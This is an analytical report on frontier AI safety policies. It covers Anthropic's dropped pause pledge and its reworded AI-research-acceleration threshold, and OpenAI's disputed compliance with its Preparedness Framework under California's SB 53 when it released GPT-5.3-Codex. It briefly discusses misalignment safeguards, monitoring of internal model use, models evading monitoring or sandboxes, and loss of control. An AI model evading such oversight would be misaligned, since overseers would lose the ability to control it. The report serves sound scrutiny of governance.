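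| Next safety level | Define its tests before training an ASL-3 model | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | No fixed lists of safeguards for future levels |
| Regular assessment | Tests every three months | Tests every six months | A public report on risks every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards. It said of its more ambitious recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also added public safety goals and grades itself on them.

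### Anthropic's case

Anthropic (2026) wrote that capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were also ambiguous. More powerful models were already available by the time such studies ended.

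Under the old policy, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not rule this out, and it did so in May 2025. Anthropic could therefore take precautions despite the ambiguity, but the ambiguity made it hard to persuade anyone else to take them. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would be a public signal that prompted governments and rivals to act together. By 2026, it wrote, US politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth.

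Anthropic's main argument for removing the pledge was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could just as well have made it in 2023, when it promised to pause anyway.

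Anthropic also argued that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for a single company. It quoted a report in which the research organization RAND found that meeting its highest standard for protecting weights, security level 5, was "currently not possible". This example is somewhat off target because the new policy recommends roughly level 4 for the thresholds Anthropic once tied to ASL-4. Anthropic had also promised to pause if it could not build a safeguard in time, so the difficulty of building one is no reason to drop the promise unless pausing would itself do harm.

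Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, made that further argument in a long defense. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments, which suggested an escape clause. He later joined Anthropic, and he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He says that he never saw a voluntary pause as a main goal, and that he wanted these policies to push companies to build safeguards and to give lawmakers something to copy.

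He says the old policy worked well where it set a hard but achievable target. Protecting models against people who wanted help with weapons took cooperation from many parts of the company, and he doubts it would have happened without the policy. But Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect the model weights from hostile states by then without something close to a pause, possibly for years. He thought pausing alone in the current political climate would make Anthropic look deluded and encourage its rivals.

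Karnofsky also argued that the pledge distorted Anthropic's judgment of risk. If a company has to stop work when it admits that a model is dangerous, its staff will feel pressure to conclude that the model is not dangerous. This is a strong objection to a pledge that a company enforces against itself, but it could equally be a reason to let an outside judge decide. Karnofsky thinks that would be hard to arrange because no established organization does this work.

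### What employees said

Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that supports AI safety researchers, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. The phrase comes from the story of Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering toward them, so he had his sailors tie him to the mast and ordered them not to untie him even if he begged.

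Habryka had been asking about an older dispute over whether Anthropic had promised not to push forward the state of AI capabilities. He believed it had made that promise and broken it. Many employees denied that it had ever made one. Another critic says Amodei gave early investors such an assurance. Without an agreed text, the two sides could not establish what the promise would have forbidden. "Pushing the frontier" might mean releasing the most capable model on the market, training one in private, or publishing methods that help others. According to Habryka, employees contrasted these vague assurances with the Responsible Scaling Policy, which they called an explicit commitment he should hold Anthropic to.

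He remembers some of them saying that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned more. He says none of them described it as conditional on rivals adopting similar policies. Other critics had expected Anthropic to adjust its tests and safeguards, but not to drop the if-then structure. One wrote that people had chosen jobs partly because they trusted the pledge.

Karnofsky replied that he had seen many such complaints but few details about who had promised what to whom. Critics had quoted an Anthropic researcher's earlier defense of the policy, and the researcher said they were misreading it. The researcher had argued that the text made the conditions for a pause clear, not that the text would never change.

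Habryka's evidence is one person's memory of private conversations, and he does not name the employees. But others had the same impression. Williams and Freund, who on balance came to favor the new policy, write that Anthropic made the pledge appear binding and failed to correct people who took it that way. Karnofsky himself accepted that the old policy easily gave this impression, and that Anthropic was responsible.

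### Three different charges

Critics have accused Anthropic of breaking a promise, changing one, and letting people think its promise was firmer than it was. The evidence is much stronger for some of these charges than for others.

Anthropic does not seem to have broken the pledge to pause. When it could no longer rule out that a model had reached ASL-3, it put the required safeguards in place, although it had just narrowed one of them. Two weeks before the rewrite, it judged that its newest model had not crossed the next threshold, on AI research, though it was finding that harder to rule out. Anthropic made both judgments itself, but nobody has pointed to a date when the pledge required a pause and Anthropic kept training.

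Anthropic changed the promise openly. It published the new text, kept the old versions online and explained what it was giving up. Karnofsky started pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, so it took about a year, and he objects to the suggestion that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes. But the first version had led readers to expect small changes except in an emergency. Normally the person who receives a promise decides whether to release the person who made it, but the people who had relied on this one had no vote on the change.

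Williams and Freund think the change was better than the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, but in its own view that would have left it unable to do safety research. It could also have kept the pledge and used the escape clause later, but then it would have had a reason to claim that its own models added little to the danger. By dropping the pledge early, Anthropic at least let the public know its position.

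The third charge is the best supported, but it needs some care because the written pledge was quite firm. Employees who said that Anthropic had committed to a pause were describing the text accurately. The pledge was weak because Anthropic's board could vote to amend it and, after October 2024, also because of the escape clause. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the previous policy had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", although a footnote in that policy said otherwise. Outsiders could hardly be expected to give much weight to a footnote that Anthropic's own drafters could overlook.

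### Would sharper wording have kept the pledge?

More precise thresholds would probably have led Anthropic to drop the pledge sooner. The most precise threshold in the first version was the one for autonomy, with its listed tasks and 50 percent success rate. Anthropic removed it after thirteen months for the sensible reason that it no longer thought those abilities called for ASL-3 safeguards. A company that can rewrite its thresholds will rewrite the ones that seem likely to force a burdensome decision for little benefit, and precise thresholds make such a decision hard to avoid. The vague threshold for biological weapons lasted longer, partly because Anthropic could take precautions while it continued to study whether a model had crossed it.

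A more precise rule for amendments might have kept the pledge alive for longer. For example:

> Anthropic may weaken or remove its promise to pause only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust votes to approve the change and Anthropic publishes the new text at least 180 days before it takes effect. Any model whose training begins before that date stays under the old text.

Under this rule, the February 2026 rewrite could not have taken effect until August 23, and the old pledge would still have applied to any model Anthropic began training before then. Critics could have objected before the change took effect. The change would also have needed the trust's consent, whereas the actual policy only required Anthropic to consult the trust.

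The rule would have had drawbacks. Karnofsky's strongest point is that a rigid commitment can force a company to do something that even the people who wanted the commitment no longer think is a good idea. Anthropic might have refused to sign such a rule in 2023, and fewer companies might have copied its policy. The rule also wouldn't have stopped executives who wanted to avoid a pause from deciding that no model had crossed a threshold, which would have left the pledge in place but without effect.

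Clearer wording would have been the easiest way to avoid the false impression. Habryka suggested that Anthropic should have presented the policy as a statement of its current intentions, which it kept the right to change. Saying so next to the promise to pause would have lost the company some goodwill and perhaps some recruits. But it would have been accurate, and employees would have had less reason to tell people that the company had made a binding commitment.

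### The commitments that remain

Anthropic still promises to hold back its models in some circumstances. The commitments below come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026 and was still the newest version Anthropic listed on December 2.

| Scenario | Promise | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | How long "soon" is, and how large a lead is "significant" |
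| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it can | How Anthropic would know about safeguards its rivals keep private |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily delay | What counts as a significant effort |

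Most of these phrases are too vague for even a clairvoyant to judge without asking Anthropic what they meant. The promises to delay in the first two scenarios also don't cover the case that worries Anthropic most. If even one careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic does not have a clear lead and its competitors are not all safe. "Highly capable" refers to the threshold on AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 it had met this threshold, on the basis of the models it expected to build. The first promise may therefore depend mainly on how close Anthropic thinks its rivals are.

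Karnofsky describes these commitments as a signal of intentions rather than a solution to the coordination problem, and expects them to do little good or harm. He says that Anthropic often can't know how capable its competitors' unreleased models are or how well the competitors protect them, and he did not want the company to promise a costly delay whenever it lacked that knowledge.

Anthropic can also pause even if none of these conditions is met. The policy has said so explicitly since April 2026, and in the current version Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer. Anthropic has since delayed a new model's release by six weeks (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Karnofsky has a private document on when he thinks Anthropic should pause alone, and has said he may adapt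 it for publication. Even a nonbinding list would let outsiders compare Anthropic's later decisions with what one of its own advisers had considered good reasons to pause.

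## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model depend on the term "highly capable", which it uses for models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic reworded this threshold twice in 2026, and on November 10 it told investors that it had met the threshold. In the days before, well-informed people who had read the same definition disagreed about whether Anthropic had already met it.

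Anthropic wants early warning of a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them even more. Such a loop could quickly bring on the other dangers that Anthropic's policy covers, including new biological weapons. Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split this into two thresholds, one for AI that could fully automate entry-level research work and one for AI that could dramatically speed up progress.

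### Three wordings in five months

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the February rewrite that removed Anthropic's pledge to pause, sets the threshold with a single short test. A model meets it if Anthropic itself judges that the model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one year.

That sentence can be read in two ways. Suppose a new model lets Anthropic's researchers finish in one year the work that used to take them two. On the first reading, which concerns the researchers' work, the model has compressed two years into one. The second reading concerns how fast Anthropic's models improve. They might be improving only slightly faster than before, because AI progress also comes from companies buying more chips, and researchers must still wait for experiments to run. On this reading, the threshold is much further away.

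Anthropic chose the second reading in April. The test in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compares rates of progress, and a footnote explains that doubling the rate "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. In July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) changed the baseline for the doubling.

| Part of the test | Version 3.0, February 24 | Version 3.1, April 2 | Version 3.4, July 8 |
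|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A model could fit two years of progress into one | Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate of progress | Same as April |
| Baseline | Progress from 2018 to 2024 | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI | That rate, and also the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models |
| Cause | Not stated | Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling | Same as April |
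| Outlook | Not stated | If the trend continues, it "could lead" to even greater acceleration | If the trend continues, it "seems likely to lead" to even greater acceleration |
| Other way to meet it | None | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | Same as April |

Anthropic made the July change because of a case that had come up in discussion. Suppose that AI improved by 10 points a year on some index before AI systems contributed much to research. Without their help, progress would now have slowed to 5 points a year, but with it, progress continues at 10. Anthropic would have crossed the threshold under the April wording, because 10 is twice 5, but not under the July wording, because AI is improving no faster than before. Anthropic wrote that it wanted the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement".

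Anthropic published its reason, which is sound. But the new wording could only make the threshold harder to cross, and it took effect a week before the cutoff date for the company's next risk report. The April change also made the threshold harder to check, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be progressing without AI, whereas progress from 2018 to 2024 is a fixed record that people can at least argue about.

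### Why a doubled rate means 81-fold growth

Anthropic explains the doubled rate with an example. In a normal year, computing power triples and better methods make it go three times as far, so models improve as much as they would with nine times the computing power. A doubled rate fits two such years into one:

Normal rate: 3 × 3 = 9-fold growth in a year  
Doubled rate: 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth in a year

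Because growth compounds, doubling the first figure to 18-fold growth in a year raises the growth rate to only about 1.3 times normal (log 18 / log 9 = 1.32).

The example also shows why researchers' productivity must increase much more than twofold. If computing power still triples, better methods must supply the remaining factor of 27 (81 / 3), which normally takes three years (3 × 3 × 3). Researchers would therefore have to make discoveries three times as fast. Tripling their labor would not be enough, because they also need chips to test their ideas.

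Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labor and computing power for experiments matter equally. If researchers get no extra computing power, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of their labor, so tripling that speed takes nine times the labor. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times the labor, then raises the estimate to about ten times because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

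Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models speed up their work by a factor of about 12, which is close to Cotra's figure but only weakly supports it. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey, partly because it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

If Anthropic had chosen the productivity reading, it would probably have crossed the threshold by the spring of 2026. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from the company's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Although code is only part of research, every model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, provided the new code was as good as the old. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Even so, the productivity reading required only a doubling of researchers'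 productivity, whereas the other reading of the February sentence required perhaps a tenfold increase.

### From "less than a factor of 2" to a crossed threshold

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, covering the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the passage Zinner quotes, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators (signs that appear before benchmark results) pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the 2025 speedup, but believed its models had since become a key reason the faster pace continued.

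The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean 76-fold growth in a year instead of 81-fold.

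METR rightly suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's phrase was true of its central estimate, but it sounded like a clear no. If Anthropic had given a probability, such as a 40 percent chance that the rate had doubled, readers would have known how close the judgment was.

On November 5, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

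METR also released a broader study that day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate applied to well-specified tasks and that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

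Cotra compared the study's findings with the policy and wrote the next day that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the redacted evidence.

Meanwhile, Anthropic kept revising a paragraph on the subject in the filings for its stock-market listing. Zinner compared three versions:

- October 26: in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred".
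- November 2: it added that this had already happened in the past, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- November 10: it announced that it had determined it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

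On November 9, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading.

### Why informed readers disagreed

The estimates are so close to a doubling that small choices decide the answer.

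| Comparison | Factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's recent pace against its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, in METR's overall judgment | About 2 |
| Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 against the earlier trend | 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, across other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same index, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
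| A leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's recent pace against its likely pace without AI's help | About 1.7 |

The last row matters because version 3.4 has two baselines. Cotra's summary of the test compares progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. By METR's overall judgment, Anthropic just about passes that comparison. But its pace must also be double what Anthropic would expect without AI's help. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, other factors would have raised it to 1.2 on their own:

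2 / 1.2 = 1.67

Anthropic falls short of the threshold on this baseline. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also estimate that METR's figures imply an AI-driven speedup of about 1.7. For AI to have doubled the pace by itself, with the same 80 percent share, the total would have to be about 2.7 times the old rate. A total that high would still not surprise METR.

The test is harder to apply because its parts are hard to reconcile. The clause about causes requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and 80 percent is surely substantial. That clause would be nearly redundant if Anthropic had to show that AI alone had doubled the pace. A reader who takes the clause as the main test of AI's role will conclude that Anthropic reached the threshold, while one who applies both baselines strictly will conclude that it fell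 just short.

The historical baseline can also be chosen in more than one way. Anthropic's threshold uses the fastest extended rate of progress achieved without significant help from AI, but METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest qualifying stretch were 20 percent quicker than the average for that period, a factor of 2 relative to the average would again be 1.67 relative to the fastest stretch.

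There may well have been such a stretch. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three of its four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models' scores have been rising two to three times as fast as those of other models. If people invented reasoning models without much help from AI, the progress those models brought belongs in the baseline.

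Nobody can rerun the past year without AI to see how much it contributed to the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training is not the explanation. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 than they do now. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause, so outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure, which METR itself calls substantially uncertain.

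Measurement error alone would leave the question open. The index in the table is Anthropic's version of one that Epoch AI built by combining many benchmarks. After a year of data, its confidence interval includes both a speedup of one half and a near tripling. METR suggests that the figure is lower with all developers included either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

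The index is also only a proxy, since the policy refers to "aggregate capabilities" and most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Even perfect measurements would not settle the last condition, that the trend is likely to lead to greater acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. But Cotra's model gives some reason for doubt, because improvements get harder to find, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at the new rate. Cotra still thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly as the models improve.

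### Counting what Anthropic expects

The word "expect" allowed Anthropic to declare the threshold met without first settling these arguments. There is a good case for including it, because benchmarks measure finished models, which reflect research done months earlier. Suppose research at a company suddenly doubles in speed in January. The first model to benefit might finish training in the summer, and the company would need results from several more to tell a new trend from one unusually good model. It might not be sure until the following January, when it would already have made two years' worth of progress at the old speed.

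Anthropic told investors that it had recognized an acceleration only afterward, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values both below and above a doubling. If Anthropic had promised to act only on an observed doubling, it could still be waiting for better data.

The drawback is that the policy does not specify how likely the doubling has to be, or how soon it has to come, to count as expected. Two people who both see a 40 percent chance of a doubling within a year could disagree about whether they expect one. Lifland and colleagues now forecast that AI good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. Anyone who agrees would expect the doubling, and so would say that Anthropic has already met the threshold, regardless of current benchmark results.

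Outsiders also cannot check the forecast behind the November determination. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that redactions kept it from sharing. If progress does not double, Anthropic can say that it only expected it to. A more precise rule would be short:

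Anthropic meets the threshold when it estimates at least a 50 percent chance that its models will improve at least twice as fast over the next twelve months as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. It will publish this estimate in every risk report, and when it publishes the first one, it will also publish its method for measuring the improvement.

Anthropic would then have had to put a number in its August report, and anyone could score the forecast a year later. The rule ignores how much of the progress is due to AI, because nobody can measure that reliably, so it could sometimes trigger because Anthropic bought more chips. That seems acceptable for an early warning. Anthropic could still bias its estimate, but a series of published forecasts would reveal repeated bias.

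### What meeting the threshold required

Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow its research, except in the scenarios that depend on what its rivals do. The policy lists five things the company will do at this level:

- pursue ambitious research on protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep records of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or by AI systems
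- test Claude's alignment systematically, including by examining how the model works internally
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined
- publish risk reports on all of this, subject to review by at least one outside expert

The list has no deadlines. In a footnote, Anthropic describes the list as an overview of commitments from elsewhere in its policy and related documents, not a set of additional plans. Some of the work comes from Anthropic's safety roadmap, whose goals the company calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". The more demanding measures, such as safeguards that would stop even the chief executive from misusing a model, are only recommendations for the industry.

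Anthropic's firmest duty is to get outside review of some risk reports. If a report covers a highly capable model and is heavily redacted, Anthropic must give at least one independent reviewer a nearly complete copy, and must ask for public comments within 30 days. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold. In November, Anthropic determined that the company had met the threshold because of models it expected to build, a day after writing that its newest model had not. Read literally, the policy may therefore not require an outside review yet, even though Anthropic has met the threshold that was supposed to trigger one.

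Anthropic could easily clear this up, but it has done little to publicize the determination. Two days after the November 10 filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest entry was the August risk report. By December 2, Anthropic had not reworded the threshold again. Its next risk report is due by mid-February 2027. If that report is heavily redacted, Anthropic will have to decide whether the review is compulsory.

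The mild consequences may help explain why Anthropic determined that it had crossed the threshold while the evidence was still ambiguous. Karnofsky had argued that a company that must stop work when it admits to a danger will feel pressure not to admit it. Anthropic had little to lose and made the admission early, which is one case in favor of his argument. The mild consequences also meant that the public got a warning with few new protections.

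## OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and California's safety law

Since January 1, 2026, California law has required large AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks. Companies that break them risk a fine, whereas the only penalty for breaking the White House and Seoul pledges was embarrassment. Within six weeks of that date, The Midas Project, which had graded the Seoul signatories, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The argument depended largely on which column of a table contained the words "in conjunction with".

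### What the law requires

The law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), applies in full to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

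The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, the protections it applies when a model reaches one, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models its own staff use. The law addresses catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. An incident counts only if the model helped someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

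| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Changes to a framework | Allowed at any time, but the company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change |
| Statements | No materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following the framework, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable |
| New models | A public summary, no later than the release, of risk assessments and other steps taken under the framework |
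| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity |
| Enforcer | Only the state attorney general can sue |

The law's good-faith exception covers only statements. Its text provides no such defense for a company that fails to follow its own framework because of an honest misreading.

SB 53 sets no thresholds or protections of its own for companies to adopt. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a July 2025 draft, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' plans. That draft required companies to describe their plans "in specific detail", but the final law omits that phrase. It also omits the annual outside audits that the committee proposed, which would have checked from 2030 whether companies followed their plans.

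### The disputed clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table that gives, for each dangerous capability, the threshold, the risk a model at that level would create, and the safeguards OpenAI should have. A model is "High" for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, and treated it as High for cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. The model succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and its predecessor in 8. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out.

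When OpenAI puts a model rated High to "large-scale internal deployment", one line in the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", with examples in Appendix C.2. These safeguards would protect OpenAI and everyone else from a model that acted against its developers' intentions while OpenAI's staff were using it. The line contains no condition about autonomy, which appears instead in the risk column. There, OpenAI warns that "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to get around monitoring or sandboxing (confinement to a sealed-off part of a computer system) could undermine its control of every other risk.

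The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's High rating of the model required the safeguards, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, and said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53. In the replies Nolan reported, OpenAI disputed what the framework meant but did not dispute that the law made it binding.

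OpenAI had already published its interpretation in a note in the safety report. Critics learned of the problem partly because the company disclosed it.

### Which reading fits the text

OpenAI's reading makes sense if one reads the table from left to right. The safeguards in the last column are meant to reduce the risk in the column before it, and that risk depends on autonomy. The last column's heading also describes the safeguards as "guidelines". Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI first identifies how a model could plausibly cause severe harm in a particular deployment, then chooses safeguards on that basis. A model that can't work alone for long may have no plausible way to cause this kind of harm.

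OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity as an excuse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post reviewing the framework when it came out, concluded that a High cybersecurity rating would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards and described the role of long-range autonomy as unclear. OpenAI therefore had about ten months to fix the wording.

But the safeguards column has conditions of its own. OpenAI specified "external deployment" for one safeguard and "large-scale internal deployment" for the next, and could easily have added autonomy. Two other passages also count against its reading:

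- A separate table on long-range autonomy already calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High in any category. If the cybersecurity line applied only to autonomous models, it would add very little to this, though OpenAI labels the report a "potential response".
- Appendix C.2 lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one way to show that a model is safe enough. This would be an odd way to meet a requirement that applied only to autonomous models. Cybersecurity is the only category for which the main table requires misalignment safeguards, so the entry can't have been written mainly for another one.

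The critics have the better reading. But the appendix also shows that the two sides were closer than they seemed, because even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement by showing that the model lacked autonomy. The main difference arises when nobody knows whether the model has autonomy, because the critics' reading requires OpenAI to prove that it doesn't, while OpenAI's reading requires nothing until the company finds that it does.

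Forecasters often turn to the author's intent when a question's wording is unclear. That works less well here because OpenAI wrote the rule it was accused of breaking, and it first published its intent on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

### A threshold without a test

OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, such as those needed for a serious cyberattack. In the safety report, the company said it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding" for this ability. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests whether a model can complete tasks on a command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on these proxies and that internal experts had confirmed the result.

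The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The evidence in the safety report is mixed. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in its simulated attacks, and US government testers found the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of realistic, multi-stage attacks. When the model stopped early in Irregular's other tests, it had often asked for hints or given up, despite instructions not to.

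OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that rating, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it yet. The two abilities overlap a good deal. OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model could automate whole cyber operations, and a model that can do so against well-defended targets is close to having long-range autonomy. The definition of autonomy is somewhat stricter, because it includes tricking people when an attack requires it. Still, if OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

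OpenAI did have some protection, because it had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months. It said the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to misbehave. But the monitoring could not stop the model in the middle of a harmful action, and OpenAI conceded that the monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by stating in the framework what it would do without a reliable test:

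> OpenAI will put misalignment safeguards in place before more than 100 employees can use a model that it rates High for cybersecurity. It may leave them out only if a test named in this framework shows that the model cannot carry out a cyberattack without human direction. If no such test exists, or its result is unclear, OpenAI must put the safeguards in place.

Under the last sentence, OpenAI would have needed the safeguards in place in February. It might have delayed the model, but it could also have changed the framework, which SB 53 would have allowed if OpenAI published the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had sponsored the bill, criticized OpenAI for not updating its framework before the release and not admitting that it had not followed it. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing"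 because the law lets companies choose their own frameworks and change them as needed.

An open amendment before the release would have been legally safer than a note about ambiguity, but OpenAI would have had to announce that it was dropping a safeguard just as it released its most capable hacking model.

### After the dispute

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so critics cannot bring the question before a court themselves.

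In May, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which states that it is the company's framework for the purposes of SB 53 and that it also serves as a public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains in use, including for what OpenAI (2026) called "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements" in its announcement.

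| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Model that can automate large-scale hacking | Security controls, safeguards against misuse, and the disputed safeguards against misalignment | "Appropriate safety mitigations" |
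| Model with the most dangerous hacking abilities | Halt development until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards | Do not deploy while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers significant agents that advance the frontier | Covers them "in some cases" |
| Loss of control | Long-range autonomy still under research | Three levels, described as "exploratory" except for AI self-improvement |

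The old and new frameworks set almost the same threshold for automated hacking, but the new one has no equivalent of the disputed line about misalignment. OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to the new framework, while its Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the old one.

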